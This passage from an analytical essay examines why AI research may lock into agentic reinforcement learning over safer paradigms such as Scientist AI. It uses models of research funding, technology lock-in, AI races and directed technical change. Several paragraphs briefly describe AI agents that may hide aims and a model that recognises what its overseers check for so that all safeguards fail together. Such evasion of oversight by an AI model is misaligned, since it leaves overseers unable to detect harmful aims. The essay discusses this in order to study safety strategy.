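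In the model, an independent public funder increases company-funded scientists' advantage if it simply rewards the most productive scientists. Suppose scientists' own resources allow them anywhere from 50 to 100 trials a round, and a public agency supports anyone who runs at least 75. Half of the scientists without company money qualify. A scientist with 20 company-paid trials needs only 55 others, so 90 per cent of company-funded scientists qualify. If each public grant pays for another 100 trials, the average company-funded scientist runs 48 per cent more trials than the average scientist without company money, up from 27 per cent before the agency existed.

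The agency can avoid this by ignoring company-paid trials when it decides whom to support. Half of each group then qualifies, and the gap shrinks to 16 per cent. In the simulations, public funding clearly helped under this rule. The danger is real because many company-funded researchers in the drug case also held public grants.

In AI, the equivalent of extra trials is computing power. Researchers who already think agentic RL is promising are more likely to take jobs working on it, where they can run larger experiments than almost anyone at a university and will train younger colleagues. They can also find out within hours whether an agent finishes its tasks, but finding out whether it has hidden aims takes much longer. Agreement among company researchers that agentic RL is safe enough is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from their number, even if all of them are honest. The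 same is true of agreement among researchers whom donors chose for their concern about agents.

The model isn't evidence that agentic RL is the worse option, because the drug is worse only by assumption. But it does give public funders a reason to be cautious about awarding computing time by publication record, since doing so will tend to favour people whose records companies have already helped to build.

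### How much of the field companies account for

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs that companies narrow the field. They collected AI preprints posted up to August 2020, used an algorithm to find more than 500 topics in the abstracts, and measured how widely the research spread over those topics. One of their measures is

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

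where $p_i$ is topic $i$'s share of the research and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same paper. With two topics at a distance of 1, an even split scores 0.5 and a 90/10 split scores 0.18.

The diversity of topics in AI research rose after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017. In equal-sized samples of later papers, those with a company author covered a narrower range of topics than those without, on every measure. Compared with universities, companies worked more on reinforcement learning (RL), advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, and less on medicine, law and ethics. Companies were therefore interested in RL before today's language-model agents existed.

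The difference between companies and universities is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions on 188 organisations, controlling for how much each one published. Companies had lower diversity in 15 of them, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only five. MIT, Stanford and some other leading American universities that often work with companies were among the narrowest organisations.

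Papers with a company author also got about twice as many citations as other papers from the same year on similar topics. Companies may be steering other researchers towards their interests, or they may just write better papers. The study is descriptive, so it can't separate these explanations.

Other counts of companies' role vary widely. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity*, examined about 50,000 papers from ten leading conferences and counted only those that acknowledged company funding. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 article in *Science* on companies' lead in computing power, data and skilled people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* has the newest figures on models and publications, and Stanford HAI's education chapter has the newest figures on where people with AI doctorates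 go to work.

| What is counted | Companies' share in an earlier year | Companies' share in the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs in North America going to companies | 21% (2004) | 63% (2024) |
| Papers at leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences acknowledging company money | 0.6% (1998) | 9% (2022) |
| The ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
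| The 100 most-cited AI papers of the year | 17% (2021) | 6% (2024) |

Companies produce most notable AI models but only a small share of AI publications. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one on their own. The list is selected by hand and isn't complete, but the gap is too large for the selection to explain. In 2024, companies produced only 11.5 per cent of AI publications, and public bodies and charities funded about half the conference papers that Gnewuch and Ruas studied.

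Companies' share of the most cited papers has fallen, perhaps because companies now keep more of their work private. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without the code used to train them.

Universities have also regained some of their share of new AI PhDs. According to *AI in Academia*, companies' share peaked at 77 per cent in 2022. The number of new PhDs then rose by 22 per cent in two years, so companies hired about as many as before and universities hired the extra graduates.

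The figures on models matter most for a safer paradigm. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, a scientist's influence depends on how many trials they can run, and in AI the decisive trials are large training runs. Universities have enough people to develop a new method and test it on a small scale, but very few could afford to show that it still works at the scale of a leading agent.

### How an early lead can become permanent

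Money that companies spent years ago can also affect which method researchers choose now. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how a technology can win because people happened to adopt it early, provided that it becomes more useful as more people use it. This is called increasing returns. Suppose technology A is worth $8+n$ to the next person after $n$ people have adopted it, and technology B is worth $5+2n$ after $n$ people have adopted B. B improves faster, and after 99 adoptions it would be worth 203 to the next user, compared with 107 for A. But the first person gets 8 from A and only 5 from B, so they choose A. The second person gets 9 from A and still only 5 from B, and the gap widens with each adoption of A, so nobody ever chooses B.

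At the start, two people could have established B by giving up 4 units between them, after which B would have been the better choice for everyone. Once ten people use A, the next seven would have to give up 49 units before B caught up. Once twenty people use A, the total is 144 units. Each person's choice of A is sensible, but it increases the total others would have to give up to establish B.

Chance can also decide which technology wins. Suppose half the users prefer A and half prefer B, the preference is worth 3 units, and each user adds 1 unit of value to the technology they choose. Once either technology is four users ahead, everyone after that will choose it, even those who prefer the other. If users arrive in random order, either technology may gain that lead, and it takes 16 choices on average.

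An investor who foresaw B's advantages could cover the early losses and profit later. Lock-in is therefore most likely when nobody can tell how good B would become, or when investors in B can't collect enough of the benefit.

The standard historical example is the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool the core and slow neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that it came to dominate nuclear power largely because of its early adoption and development, despite its reputation as the inferior design. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and funded the light-water design. Commercial firms then built larger versions of this design, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* recounts. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's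 *Pressuring light water*.

*Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says that light-water reactors blocked designs that were safer and cheaper. If so, this would be a close precedent for what critics of agentic RL fear.

The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) gives a different explanation, that the country chose light-water reactors because they did better than the alternatives when tested. The US government built experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds, including heavy-water, sodium-graphite and fast breeder designs, and light water proved the cheapest and most reliable. The government concentrated on improving light water only after the alternatives had failed in a second round of demonstrations.

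Both accounts could be partly right. The demonstrations compared a design that had received years of naval engineering with designs that had not, so they showed which reactor was best at the time but not which would have become best with equal support. Other countries provide a rough check. Canada kept backing heavy-water reactors and still gets much of its nuclear power from them, which suggests that light water's rivals could succeed with enough support. Britain backed gas-cooled reactors for decades, suffered long delays, and then bought a light-water design. American naval spending probably gave light water a large advantage, but it is much less certain that a safer and cheaper reactor would otherwise have won.

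The American case is worrying for AI because even a good reactor design could have failed by arriving too late. Utilities bought every commercial reactor in the country between 1963 and 1975, so a design that became competitive in 1980 would have found no buyers.

### Chips, skills and software

The more of the past investment in AI another method could reuse, the less firmly that investment ties the field to agentic RL. The computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available chips. Klinger and colleagues apply the idea to deep learning, whose concepts were decades old but became usable at scale only when graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to suit them. That success then attracted money for more data and chips.

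Researchers can also neglect an approach because it does not suit existing hardware. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives the example of spiking neural networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do. These networks use much less energy than ordinary neural networks, but are difficult to run on standard hardware, and few machine learning researchers have taken them up.

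Chips are a poor explanation for the neglect of today's safer candidates, though. Scientist AI and MONA both use neural networks, so they could run on the chips that companies already own. This could change if companies buy more specialised equipment. Because generating attempts takes up so much of the time in RL, a developer might choose chips that do this cheaply but are less useful for other kinds of training.

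Other investments are harder to reuse. An RL environment could help test Scientist AI's Predictor, but training the Predictor on it would break the rule of consequence-invariance. Scientist AI also needs contextualised data, and existing collections of web text aren't in that form. Engineers who have spent years learning why long RL runs fail would lose part of the advantage this experience gives them if they changed methods.

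Fishman and Hancox-Li argue that these costs change the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. In an ordinary bandit problem, the relative cost of trying a neglected machine doesn't depend on how often the gambler has played the favourite. In machine learning, each project that uses the favourite method produces software, published results and know-how that make the next one cheaper. Suppose that the first project with any method costs 100 units, and that the cost falls by a fifth each time the number of projects doubles. The eighth project with the favourite then costs 51 units and the sixty-fourth costs 26, while the first project with a rival method still costs 100. Exploring is therefore about twice as expensive as exploiting at the eighth project and almost four times as expensive at the sixty-fourth.

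Their best evidence comes from computer vision. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, overtook the older convolutional networks on image tasks, partly because of engineering improvements that other networks could also use. When researchers added these improvements to convolutional networks, they became competitive again on large sets of images. A comparison made before that work would have exaggerated how much better transformers were.

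But this example also shows that lock-in has limits. Transformers displaced convolutional networks even though these had been the standard design for years and researchers had built tools and expertise around them. The older design also caught up without anyone having to rebuild the field around it. Fishman and Hancox-Li call the path machine learning has taken "in many senses arbitrary", which seems too strong, since researchers have replaced their favourite methods several times in fifteen years.

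Switching from agentic RL to a safer paradigm would probably be harder than switching between network designs. Researchers can train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same labelled images and score both on the same test, so they could swap one for the other and keep nearly everything else. A developer who moved to Scientist AI would have to change the data, the training signal and the product.

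### Whether progress discourages alternatives

Google DeepMind researchers expect other paradigms to attract little investment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base the company's safety plans on the assumption that today's paradigm will continue. They point to its head start in equipment and expertise, and argue that while it keeps improving, companies have less reason to invest in an unproven paradigm, which is more likely to fail, takes longer to pay off, and could make existing equipment and skills worthless. They also know of no mature alternative that looks nearly as promising.

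Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as using large amounts of computing power for learning and search. The alternatives they mention are computer emulations of human minds and systems that hardly learn. Scientist AI and MONA would both fall within the current paradigm on this definition, so they aren't comparing agentic RL with safer ways of training neural networks. Their reasoning about incentives still applies to that comparison, because a company developing AI agents would face the same uncertainty, delay and loss of past investment if it switched to Scientist AI.

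Fast progress also makes it harder for an alternative approach to catch up. If METR's time horizons keep growing about tenfold a year, an alternative that takes two years to match today's agents would then be competing with agents that can complete tasks a hundred times as long.

Events since 2025 support only part of the argument. Agents have kept improving and companies have kept spending on them, but investors have also backed laboratories that reject the mainstream approach, including David Silver's and Yann LeCun's. A new company has a commercial reason to be different, since it would struggle to beat much larger rivals using the same method. It seems that investment in other approaches can grow while the mainstream one advances, even if their share of the total stays small.

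Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to get most of the investment, though they raise the objection that rising costs should make companies look for cheaper paradigms. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier system grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years. A method that needed a tenth of the money would save $90 million now and over $7 billion then. This incentive to cut costs would help safer alternatives only if they also happened to be cheaper.

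The lack of a mature alternative is also weaker evidence against the alternatives than it seems. If companies have little reason to invest in other paradigms, those paradigms will probably be immature whether or not they are any good.

Safety research can also strengthen the favoured approach. Because very capable systems might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues concentrate on safety measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods. This makes sense if they are right about the timing. But each new tool for supervising agents makes agents more attractive to companies and customers, while approaches that don't need the tool gain nothing from it. Some safety work helps both, since better ways to read a network's internals would also be useful for checking predictors.

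### Telling merit from momentum

The simplest rival explanation is that agentic RL attracts the most effort because it works best. Some of the history supports this, since the leading laboratories dropped game-playing agents for language models despite years of investment in them. New companies have also turned to RL. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, used it to train R1, although it had much less past investment to protect than Google did. Sunk costs can't explain that choice, though it wasn't fully independent, because DeepSeek used the same kind of chips and the same benchmarks as everyone else.

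A better test would compare how fast each method improves when it gets more resources. Suppose that on some set of tasks an agent fails 20 per cent of the time and a safer system fails 40 per cent of the time with the same computing power. If ten times as much computing power multiplies the agent's failure rate by 0.8 and the safer system's by 0.6, the two are level after $k$ tenfold increases, where

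$$20 \times 0.8^{k} = 40 \times 0.6^{k}$$

This gives $k \approx 2.4$, or about 250 times the original computing power. Researchers could estimate both rates of improvement from fairly small experiments. If the safer system improved no faster than the agent, it would never catch up, and neglecting it would seem reasonable. Otherwise, the field may have passed over a method that only needed more investment.

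This is less demanding than the standard set by Fishman and Hancox-Li, who say the only way to know whether an alternative would work better is to invest similar amounts of time and energy in it. Nobody could do that for every candidate. But small experiments can mislead. One run in 2016 would have made RL agents for general computer use look hopeless. So a good result is a strong reason to invest more, while a bad one is only a moderate reason to stop.

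Researchers could also repeat what happened with convolutional networks by giving a safer method every applicable engineering improvement developed for agents. If this closed most of the gap between the two, past investment would be the likely cause of the gap.

One could test whether companies select researchers in the way Holman and Bruner describe by following people who move from universities to companies. If company money changes opinions, their view of agentic RL should become more favourable after the move. If companies select people, their view should already have been more favourable than other researchers' before the move. If evidence persuades people, researchers who never work for a company should also come to view agentic RL more favourably at about the same time. Klinger and colleagues recommend a similar study to find out whether companies change what researchers work on. A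 study of agentic RL would have to start soon, while there are still enough researchers outside the companies to compare.

The results of all these tests depend on what counts as success. The heart drugs did suppress arrhythmias, so a fair contest on that measure would have favoured them. A fair contest on completed tasks might likewise show that agentic RL is the best way to get tasks done, without measuring which method is more likely to produce systems with harmful aims. The trial that revealed the drugs' danger counted deaths instead, and several of the researchers who led it had taken company money.

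## What changes when one approach can harm outsiders

Models of credit and of shared results describe how a community can best find something that works. They don't count any harm the discovery then does to people who had no part in the research. Kitcher knowingly left this out. He notes that a community wants other things besides knowledge, and suggests deciding first how much to spend on science, then how to divide that among fields, and only then how to divide each field's share among methods. That order works if every method in a field has the same side effects, but if one method is hazardous, the choice of method also affects the aims that the earlier decisions were supposed to settle.

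### Adding harm to Kitcher's model

One way to extend Kitcher's model is to give each method a value as well as a chance of success. (The extension is made here and is not in his paper.) Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be what success with methods I and II is worth to everybody, outsiders included, after subtracting the expected harm. The best split of $N$ researchers now maximises

$$v_1p_1(1-e^{-kn}) + v_2p_2(1-e^{-k(N-n)})$$

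Solving this as before gives

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln\left(\dfrac{p_1v_1}{p_2v_2}\right)}{2k}$$

The table applies this to the slow-response example, with 100 researchers, $k = 0.02$, and ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3. Method II is the safer one.

| | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Best split | Value at best split | Value at credit equilibrium (91/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1 | 1 | 67/33 | 0.588 | 0.552 |
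| Harm cancels four-fifths of method I's benefit | 0.2 | 1 | 27/73 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Same harm, but only a one in ten chance that people adopt method II | 0.2 | 0.1 | 85/15 | 0.106 | 0.105 |

The credit equilibrium stays at 91/9 throughout, because researchers compete for a prize that doesn't depend on what happens to outsiders. In the second row, this split gives the community barely half the value it could have had. In the third row, the same split is almost ideal. A safer method that nobody will use is worth little, and if the chance of adoption fell below about one in eighteen, it would be best for no one to work on it. So showing that the popular method is hazardous isn't enough to show that a safer one is neglected.

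The formula fails if $v_1$ is negative, since a negative number has no logarithm, but it is still clear that nobody should work on method I, because every extra person makes things worse. (With these numbers, everyone should already have left once $v_1$ fell below 0.07.) But 91 people will still work on it. If $v_1$ is −0.2, the community's work is worth −0.05, and the world would be better off if the community did no research at all. A researcher who leaves in protest lowers method I's chance of success by only about 0.002. The main problem is then how to stop the work, and a model of how to divide it is of little help.

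The extension makes the strong assumptions that harm comes only from success and never from the research itself, that an unadopted method is worth nothing, and that people know both values. A single average may also be the wrong way to express harm. An average of 0.2 could describe a technology that reliably does moderate damage or one that is nearly always very beneficial but occasionally catastrophic, and many people would treat those differently.

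### Build something else, or make agents safer

Kitcher's assumption that only one method can succeed is a poor fit for AI, where agentic RL already works. A safer system would have to displace agents from at least some of their work. If $P_2$ is the chance that somebody gets the safer system to work, and $a$ is the chance that people then adopt it in place of agents, the expected value is

$$v_1 + aP_2(v_2 - v_1)$$

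Safety researchers can increase this by developing alternatives, which raises $P_2$, or by making agents less hazardous, which raises $v_1$. They disagree about which is the better use of their time, and much of the disagreement is about $a$.

The chance of adoption can change which improvement adds more value. Suppose $v_1$ is 0.2, $v_2$ is 1 and $P_2$ is 0.1. If adoption is certain, doubling $P_2$ adds 0.08, while a small improvement to agents that raises $v_1$ from 0.20 to 0.21 adds only 0.009. If the chance of adoption is one in ten, doubling $P_2$ adds 0.008 and the same improvement to agents adds 0.0099. Someone who thinks companies will never give up agents can therefore agree with everything critics say about the hazard and still prefer to work on agents.

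That is the strongest argument for making the dominant paradigm safer. The benefits don't depend on persuading anyone to switch, and they arrive with the next model. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), many safety researchers expected the first human-level AI to come from the same paradigm as GPT-4, probably as a larger model with added software that lets it act. A smaller number thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. The growth of agents since then supports the more common view. If that view holds until human-level AI is built, an alternative that arrives five years late will have protected nobody. Users can also turn a predictor into an agent, so $v_2$ may be lower than its proponents hope.

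The strongest argument for alternatives to making agents safer is that this approach may not work when it matters most, and that its methods may all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that most alignment techniques adjust the weights of the same kind of neural network, or its internal activity while it runs, and that it is difficult to prove anything about the safety of such networks. If five safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If a single cause can defeat them all, such as a model that recognises what its overseers are checking for, they may fail together one time in ten, and a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

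Scientist AI at least relies on different assumptions from safety work on agents. Older proposals for a safe "oracle" tried to confine a superintelligence once it had been built, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. They also argue that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate penalize coordinated deception. If they are right, its safety should be more robust to increases in capability, which is where critics expect safety work on agents to fail. But Scientist AI is still a neural network, and it could share some weaknesses with agents.

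*AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining the approaches by using Scientist AI's predictor as a guardrail for agents and surrounding the whole system with independent checks and operating controls. The design is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many people should work on each part, and it would do little to address the concerns of somebody who thinks that agents of this kind shouldn't exist.

Several hundred people already work on iterative alignment and far fewer work on alternatives, so the next researcher probably adds more by working on an alternative, unless it is very unlikely to be adopted. The chance of adoption can change, because it depends partly on customers, regulators, competitors and the amount of rivalry between developers.

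### Racing with and without a shared catastrophe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects caution. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to every other team, where $e$ is "enmity", or how much teams mind losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

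If no team knows how capable anybody is, themselves included, the calculation is short. With $n$ teams, each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. In return it accepts an extra risk of disaster of $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

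$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A large $\mu$ increases it, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains little.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when $\mu = 1$, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
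|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, $e = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e = 0.5$ | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. Teams without this information all choose the same moderate level of safety. When teams have it, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, and only a leader with a large margin can be careful without losing the lead. Public leaderboards could do some harm in this way, but the model has one race and one prize, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can learn from small accidents.

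Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little reward. An approach can be safe when people use it properly and still fail this test. Scientist AI may pass when the goal is pure prediction, if accuracy and safety do go together. It seems less likely to pass when the goal is finished work, since a company in a hurry could retrain the predictor as an agent.

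In this model a team at least weighs the disaster it might cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a race in which even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. Two players are deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, and whoever goes second gets almost nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment brings the leader 10 if it goes well, and that there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing each player 100. The leader can expect $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$, and the follower $-20$. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but leading is still 8 better than following. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the figures would be −192 and −200. The gap would still be 8, because the follower suffers the leader's catastrophe too.

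The argument depends on each player expecting the other to deploy. If your rival holds back, you do better by waiting, which gets you 0, than by deploying, which gets you −12. Tan acknowledges a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their players choose before the race starts, while his are already racing. We can't tell from either model which one describes AI companies. Together, they are a reason to think that warnings about catastrophe will do more to slow a race if each side can also see what the other is doing.

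Competition can improve safety when the harm falls on paying customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a theoretical market in which firms build products on an AI model and bear the costs of its failures. These firms therefore pay more for access to a safer model, and stiffer competition between them generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. This could explain why companies work hard to stop coding agents from deleting their customers' files. The incentive is much weaker for harms that fall mainly on strangers.

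### Why racers choose the quick project

Rivalry also affects which projects people choose. *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) shows that firms may race for easy inventions when society would gain more from a harder one. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) uses an epidemic as an example. A vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment 6, but whichever comes second is worth half as much because it has less left to do. Inventing the vaccine first yields $10 + 3 = 13$, and inventing the treatment first yields $6 + 5 = 11$. If enough firms are working that both will arrive soon, they should all start with the vaccine.

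If the treatment is instead twice as quick to find as the vaccine, a firm's chance of being first is worth $2 \times 6 = 12$ per unit of time with the treatment and $1 \times 10 = 10$ with the vaccine. A lone firm would also care about what it could invent afterwards, but a firm with 49 rivals has only a one in fifty chance of winning the reward for that later invention. As the field gets more crowded, each firm therefore cares more about being first and less about being best. A larger reward for everything in the field makes this worse by attracting more firms.

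Bryan and colleagues looked for the effect in the first six months of Covid-19, before governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. Vaccines made up 46 per cent of new drug projects before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19 per cent afterwards. Part of the fall occurred because many of the later firms had never made a vaccine. The share choosing vaccines also fell among firms with relevant experience, from 76 to 51 per cent, though that comparison rests on only 80 projects. They estimate that an ideal planner would have had 74 per cent more firms working on vaccines. Most of this gap arose because a firm earns only part of what a vaccine is worth to society. The part due to racing, which they put at 10.2 per cent, would have remained even if firms had earned a vaccine's full social value.

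Agentic RL resembles the treatment because it is quicker to develop, and a safer paradigm might resemble the vaccine. A good agent would also reduce what customers will pay for a safer system later. The comparison depends on the safer system being worth more in the end, which is disputed. Racing may also contribute less to the problem than the fact that nobody pays a company for the catastrophes it avoids. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds a related distortion, in which competitive markets put too much effort into the areas with the highest returns.

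A non-profit that enters the race doesn't necessarily help. In Bryan and colleagues' model, any new rival makes firms more anxious to be first, so a large non-profit working on the vaccine may push firms further towards the treatment. LawZero is probably too small to have this effect on AI companies, but a much larger public project might. Prizes and patents don't solve the problem either if they reward whatever firms invent. Bryan and Lemus conclude that a policy has to consider the inventions firms could have made but didn't.

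### Clean and dirty technology

Economists have studied a similar problem in energy, where the established technology harms outsiders and the cleaner one starts far behind. The field is called directed technical change, because it asks what makes inventors work on one kind of technology and not another. In the model of Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, an economy produces its output from a clean input and a dirty one, and every scientist chooses which of the two to improve. The relative profit from clean research is

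$$\frac{\Pi_c}{\Pi_d} = \frac{\eta_c}{\eta_d} \times \left(\frac{p_c}{p_d}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \times \frac{L_c}{L_d} \times \frac{A_c}{A_d}$$

where $\eta$ is a scientist's chance of success, $p$ the price of the input, $L$ the number of workers producing it, $A$ the productivity that past research has achieved, and $\alpha$ the share of machines in production. The price term favours the backward technology, whose product is scarcer. The last two terms favour the advanced one, which has the larger market and more knowledge to build on.

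Which side wins depends on how easily one input can replace the other, a quantity economists call the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. If scientists are equally likely to succeed with either, the ratio comes to roughly

$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

With $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\varepsilon = 4$, the exponent is 2, so a clean technology that is half as productive as the dirty one offers about a quarter of the profit. Scientists therefore improve the dirty technology, which widens the gap and gives the next generation even less reason to switch. Without intervention, this process ends in environmental disaster.

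A temporary subsidy for clean research can reverse the process. If clean technology starts at half the productivity of dirty technology and improves by 10 per cent a period while dirty technology stands still, it catches up in about seven periods. After that, scientists prefer it without a subsidy. If the government waits five periods first, and dirty technology improves by 10 per cent in each, catching up then takes about twelve periods, so the delay lengthens the subsidy as well as adding pollution.

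Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines the subsidy with a tax on dirty production. Producers ignore the damage they do today, and scientists ignore how their choices affect what later scientists can build on. A tax alone could fix both problems, but it would have to be so high that it cut today's output by more than the damage justified. The subsidy redirects research directly, so the tax only has to deal with the pollution.

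These hopeful results hold only if the two inputs are close substitutes. If they are weak substitutes, better clean technology makes the whole economy richer, which also raises demand for the dirty input, and the policy has to be permanent. If they are complements, so that using more of one means using more of the other, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster.

There is good evidence for the basic mechanism. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion and others) studied car-industry patents across 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices did more research on clean cars and less on dirty ones. It also found that a firm's past research influenced which kind of research it did next.

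Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, disputes the assumption by Acemoglu and colleagues that clean technology gains nothing from advances in dirty technology. Tesla's engineers, for example, built their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries. Donald uses patent citations to estimate how much technologies borrow from one another, and concludes that American transport and electricity aren't locked into dirty technology, so modest, steady support can shift them without an enormous initial push. But the shift would be slow. With a $51 carbon price and a 30 per cent subsidy, getting halfway to the new balance would take 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity.

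AI looks closer to Donald's case, since Scientist AI could reuse much of what developers have built for its competitors. That makes lock-in less of a concern, but a transition that takes 83 years to get halfway would still be too slow if dangerous agents arrive within ten. Software can presumably change faster than power stations, though.

### When a cleaner version of the old technology wins

The energy literature also contains a warning for people who want to make agents safer. Natural gas emits much less carbon than coal, and from about 2007 new drilling methods made it cheap in the United States. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, estimate that cheap gas reduced emissions from American electricity by about 4.5 per cent in the short run. But it also made research on renewable energy less profitable. Renewables' share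 of American patents fell from 1.9 per cent in 2009 to 0.8 per cent in 2016. In their simulations, emissions from electricity are 30 to 35 per cent higher by 2100 than without the cheap gas.

Safety work on agents, such as the measures that Shah and colleagues plan, could have the same effect by making a hazardous paradigm just acceptable enough to keep. The comparison is limited, though, because gas displaced renewables by being cheap, while safety measures often make agents more expensive. They would discourage alternatives mainly where customers had been avoiding agents for fear of accidents. Burning gas also always releases carbon, whereas nobody knows how far the hazard from agents can be reduced. According to the gas study, the boom would have made people considerably better off with higher carbon taxes and larger subsidies for clean technology, which suggests supporting alternatives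 alongside safety work on agents rather than instead of it.

### Where AI differs from energy

Electricity from a wind farm can directly replace electricity from a coal plant. For work like fixing bugs, a predictor that identifies the better of two fixes is at best a weak substitute for an agent that fixes the bug overnight, so support for the safer paradigm might have to be permanent. A predictor used as a guardrail is a complement to agents, because a company that runs more agents wants more guardrails. The bleak result for complements doesn't carry over to guardrails, because a guardrail makes each agent less harmful, while a wind farm doesn't make coal plants any cleaner.

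The harm from AI may also be harder to foresee. In the 2012 model, pollution rises in step with dirty production and everyone can see the disaster coming, but the worst harm from AI might come from one system, with little warning. This makes a hopeful result from a two-country version of the model less reassuring for AI. Acemoglu and colleagues find that regulation in the richer country alone may be enough if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. A country that cuts its own emissions at least reduces the total, whereas one that gives up hazardous AI is still exposed to whatever its neighbours build.

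Governments can measure carbon by the tonne, but the hazard of an AI agent is harder to measure and therefore to tax. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) observes that tests of AI agents mix up how intelligent a system is with how much it acts on its own, so a tax based on them would fall on useful ability as well as on hazard. Even a well-aimed tax might not be enough. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that firms may simply pay it as a cost of doing business, which is a particular worry when no payment can undo the harm. A research subsidy avoids some of these difficulties, because a funder can pay for work on a predictor without measuring how dangerous every agent is. But the funder still has to decide which proposals count as clean, and in AI that judgment is a hypothesis that needs testing.

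## Funding and organisations that keep alternatives alive

Subsidising research on a safer paradigm works only if researchers are willing to spend years on something that will probably fail. Ordinary scientific careers discourage this. Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that this is because researchers can read each other's publications but usually can't tell how hard a colleague worked or how risky the project was. When a project produces nothing, outsiders can't distinguish bad luck from idleness.

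### What paying for results costs

In Gross and Bergstrom's model, each researcher chooses an effort $e$ and a risk $r$, both between 0 and 1. The risk is the chance that a project yields nothing publishable even if the researcher works as hard as possible. In their numerical example, the chance of a publishable result is $e(1-r)$ and the average value of such a result is $r$, so long shots fail more often but are worth more when they work. Average output per researcher is

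$$s = e\,r\,(1-r)$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 when everyone works flat out on projects with an even chance of failing.

Researchers also have to make a living, and the example assumes that a reward $w$ is worth $\sqrt{w}$ to a researcher, so four times the reward is only twice as good. If rewards matched the value of each result, researchers would choose projects that fail a third of the time. Moving to projects that fail half the time would raise average output from 0.22 to 0.25 but lower the average worth of the rewards to researchers from 0.34 to 0.31. Paying the same for every publication would be worse, because everyone would choose the safest and least valuable projects, and paying everyone the same whether or not they publish would remove the reason to work.

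In this example, the rewards that leave researchers best off produce an output of 0.203, about a fifth below the maximum of 0.25. A planner who cared mainly about output could reach the maximum by rewarding the best discoveries very generously, but researchers would be worse off, and in academic science they largely set their own rewards.

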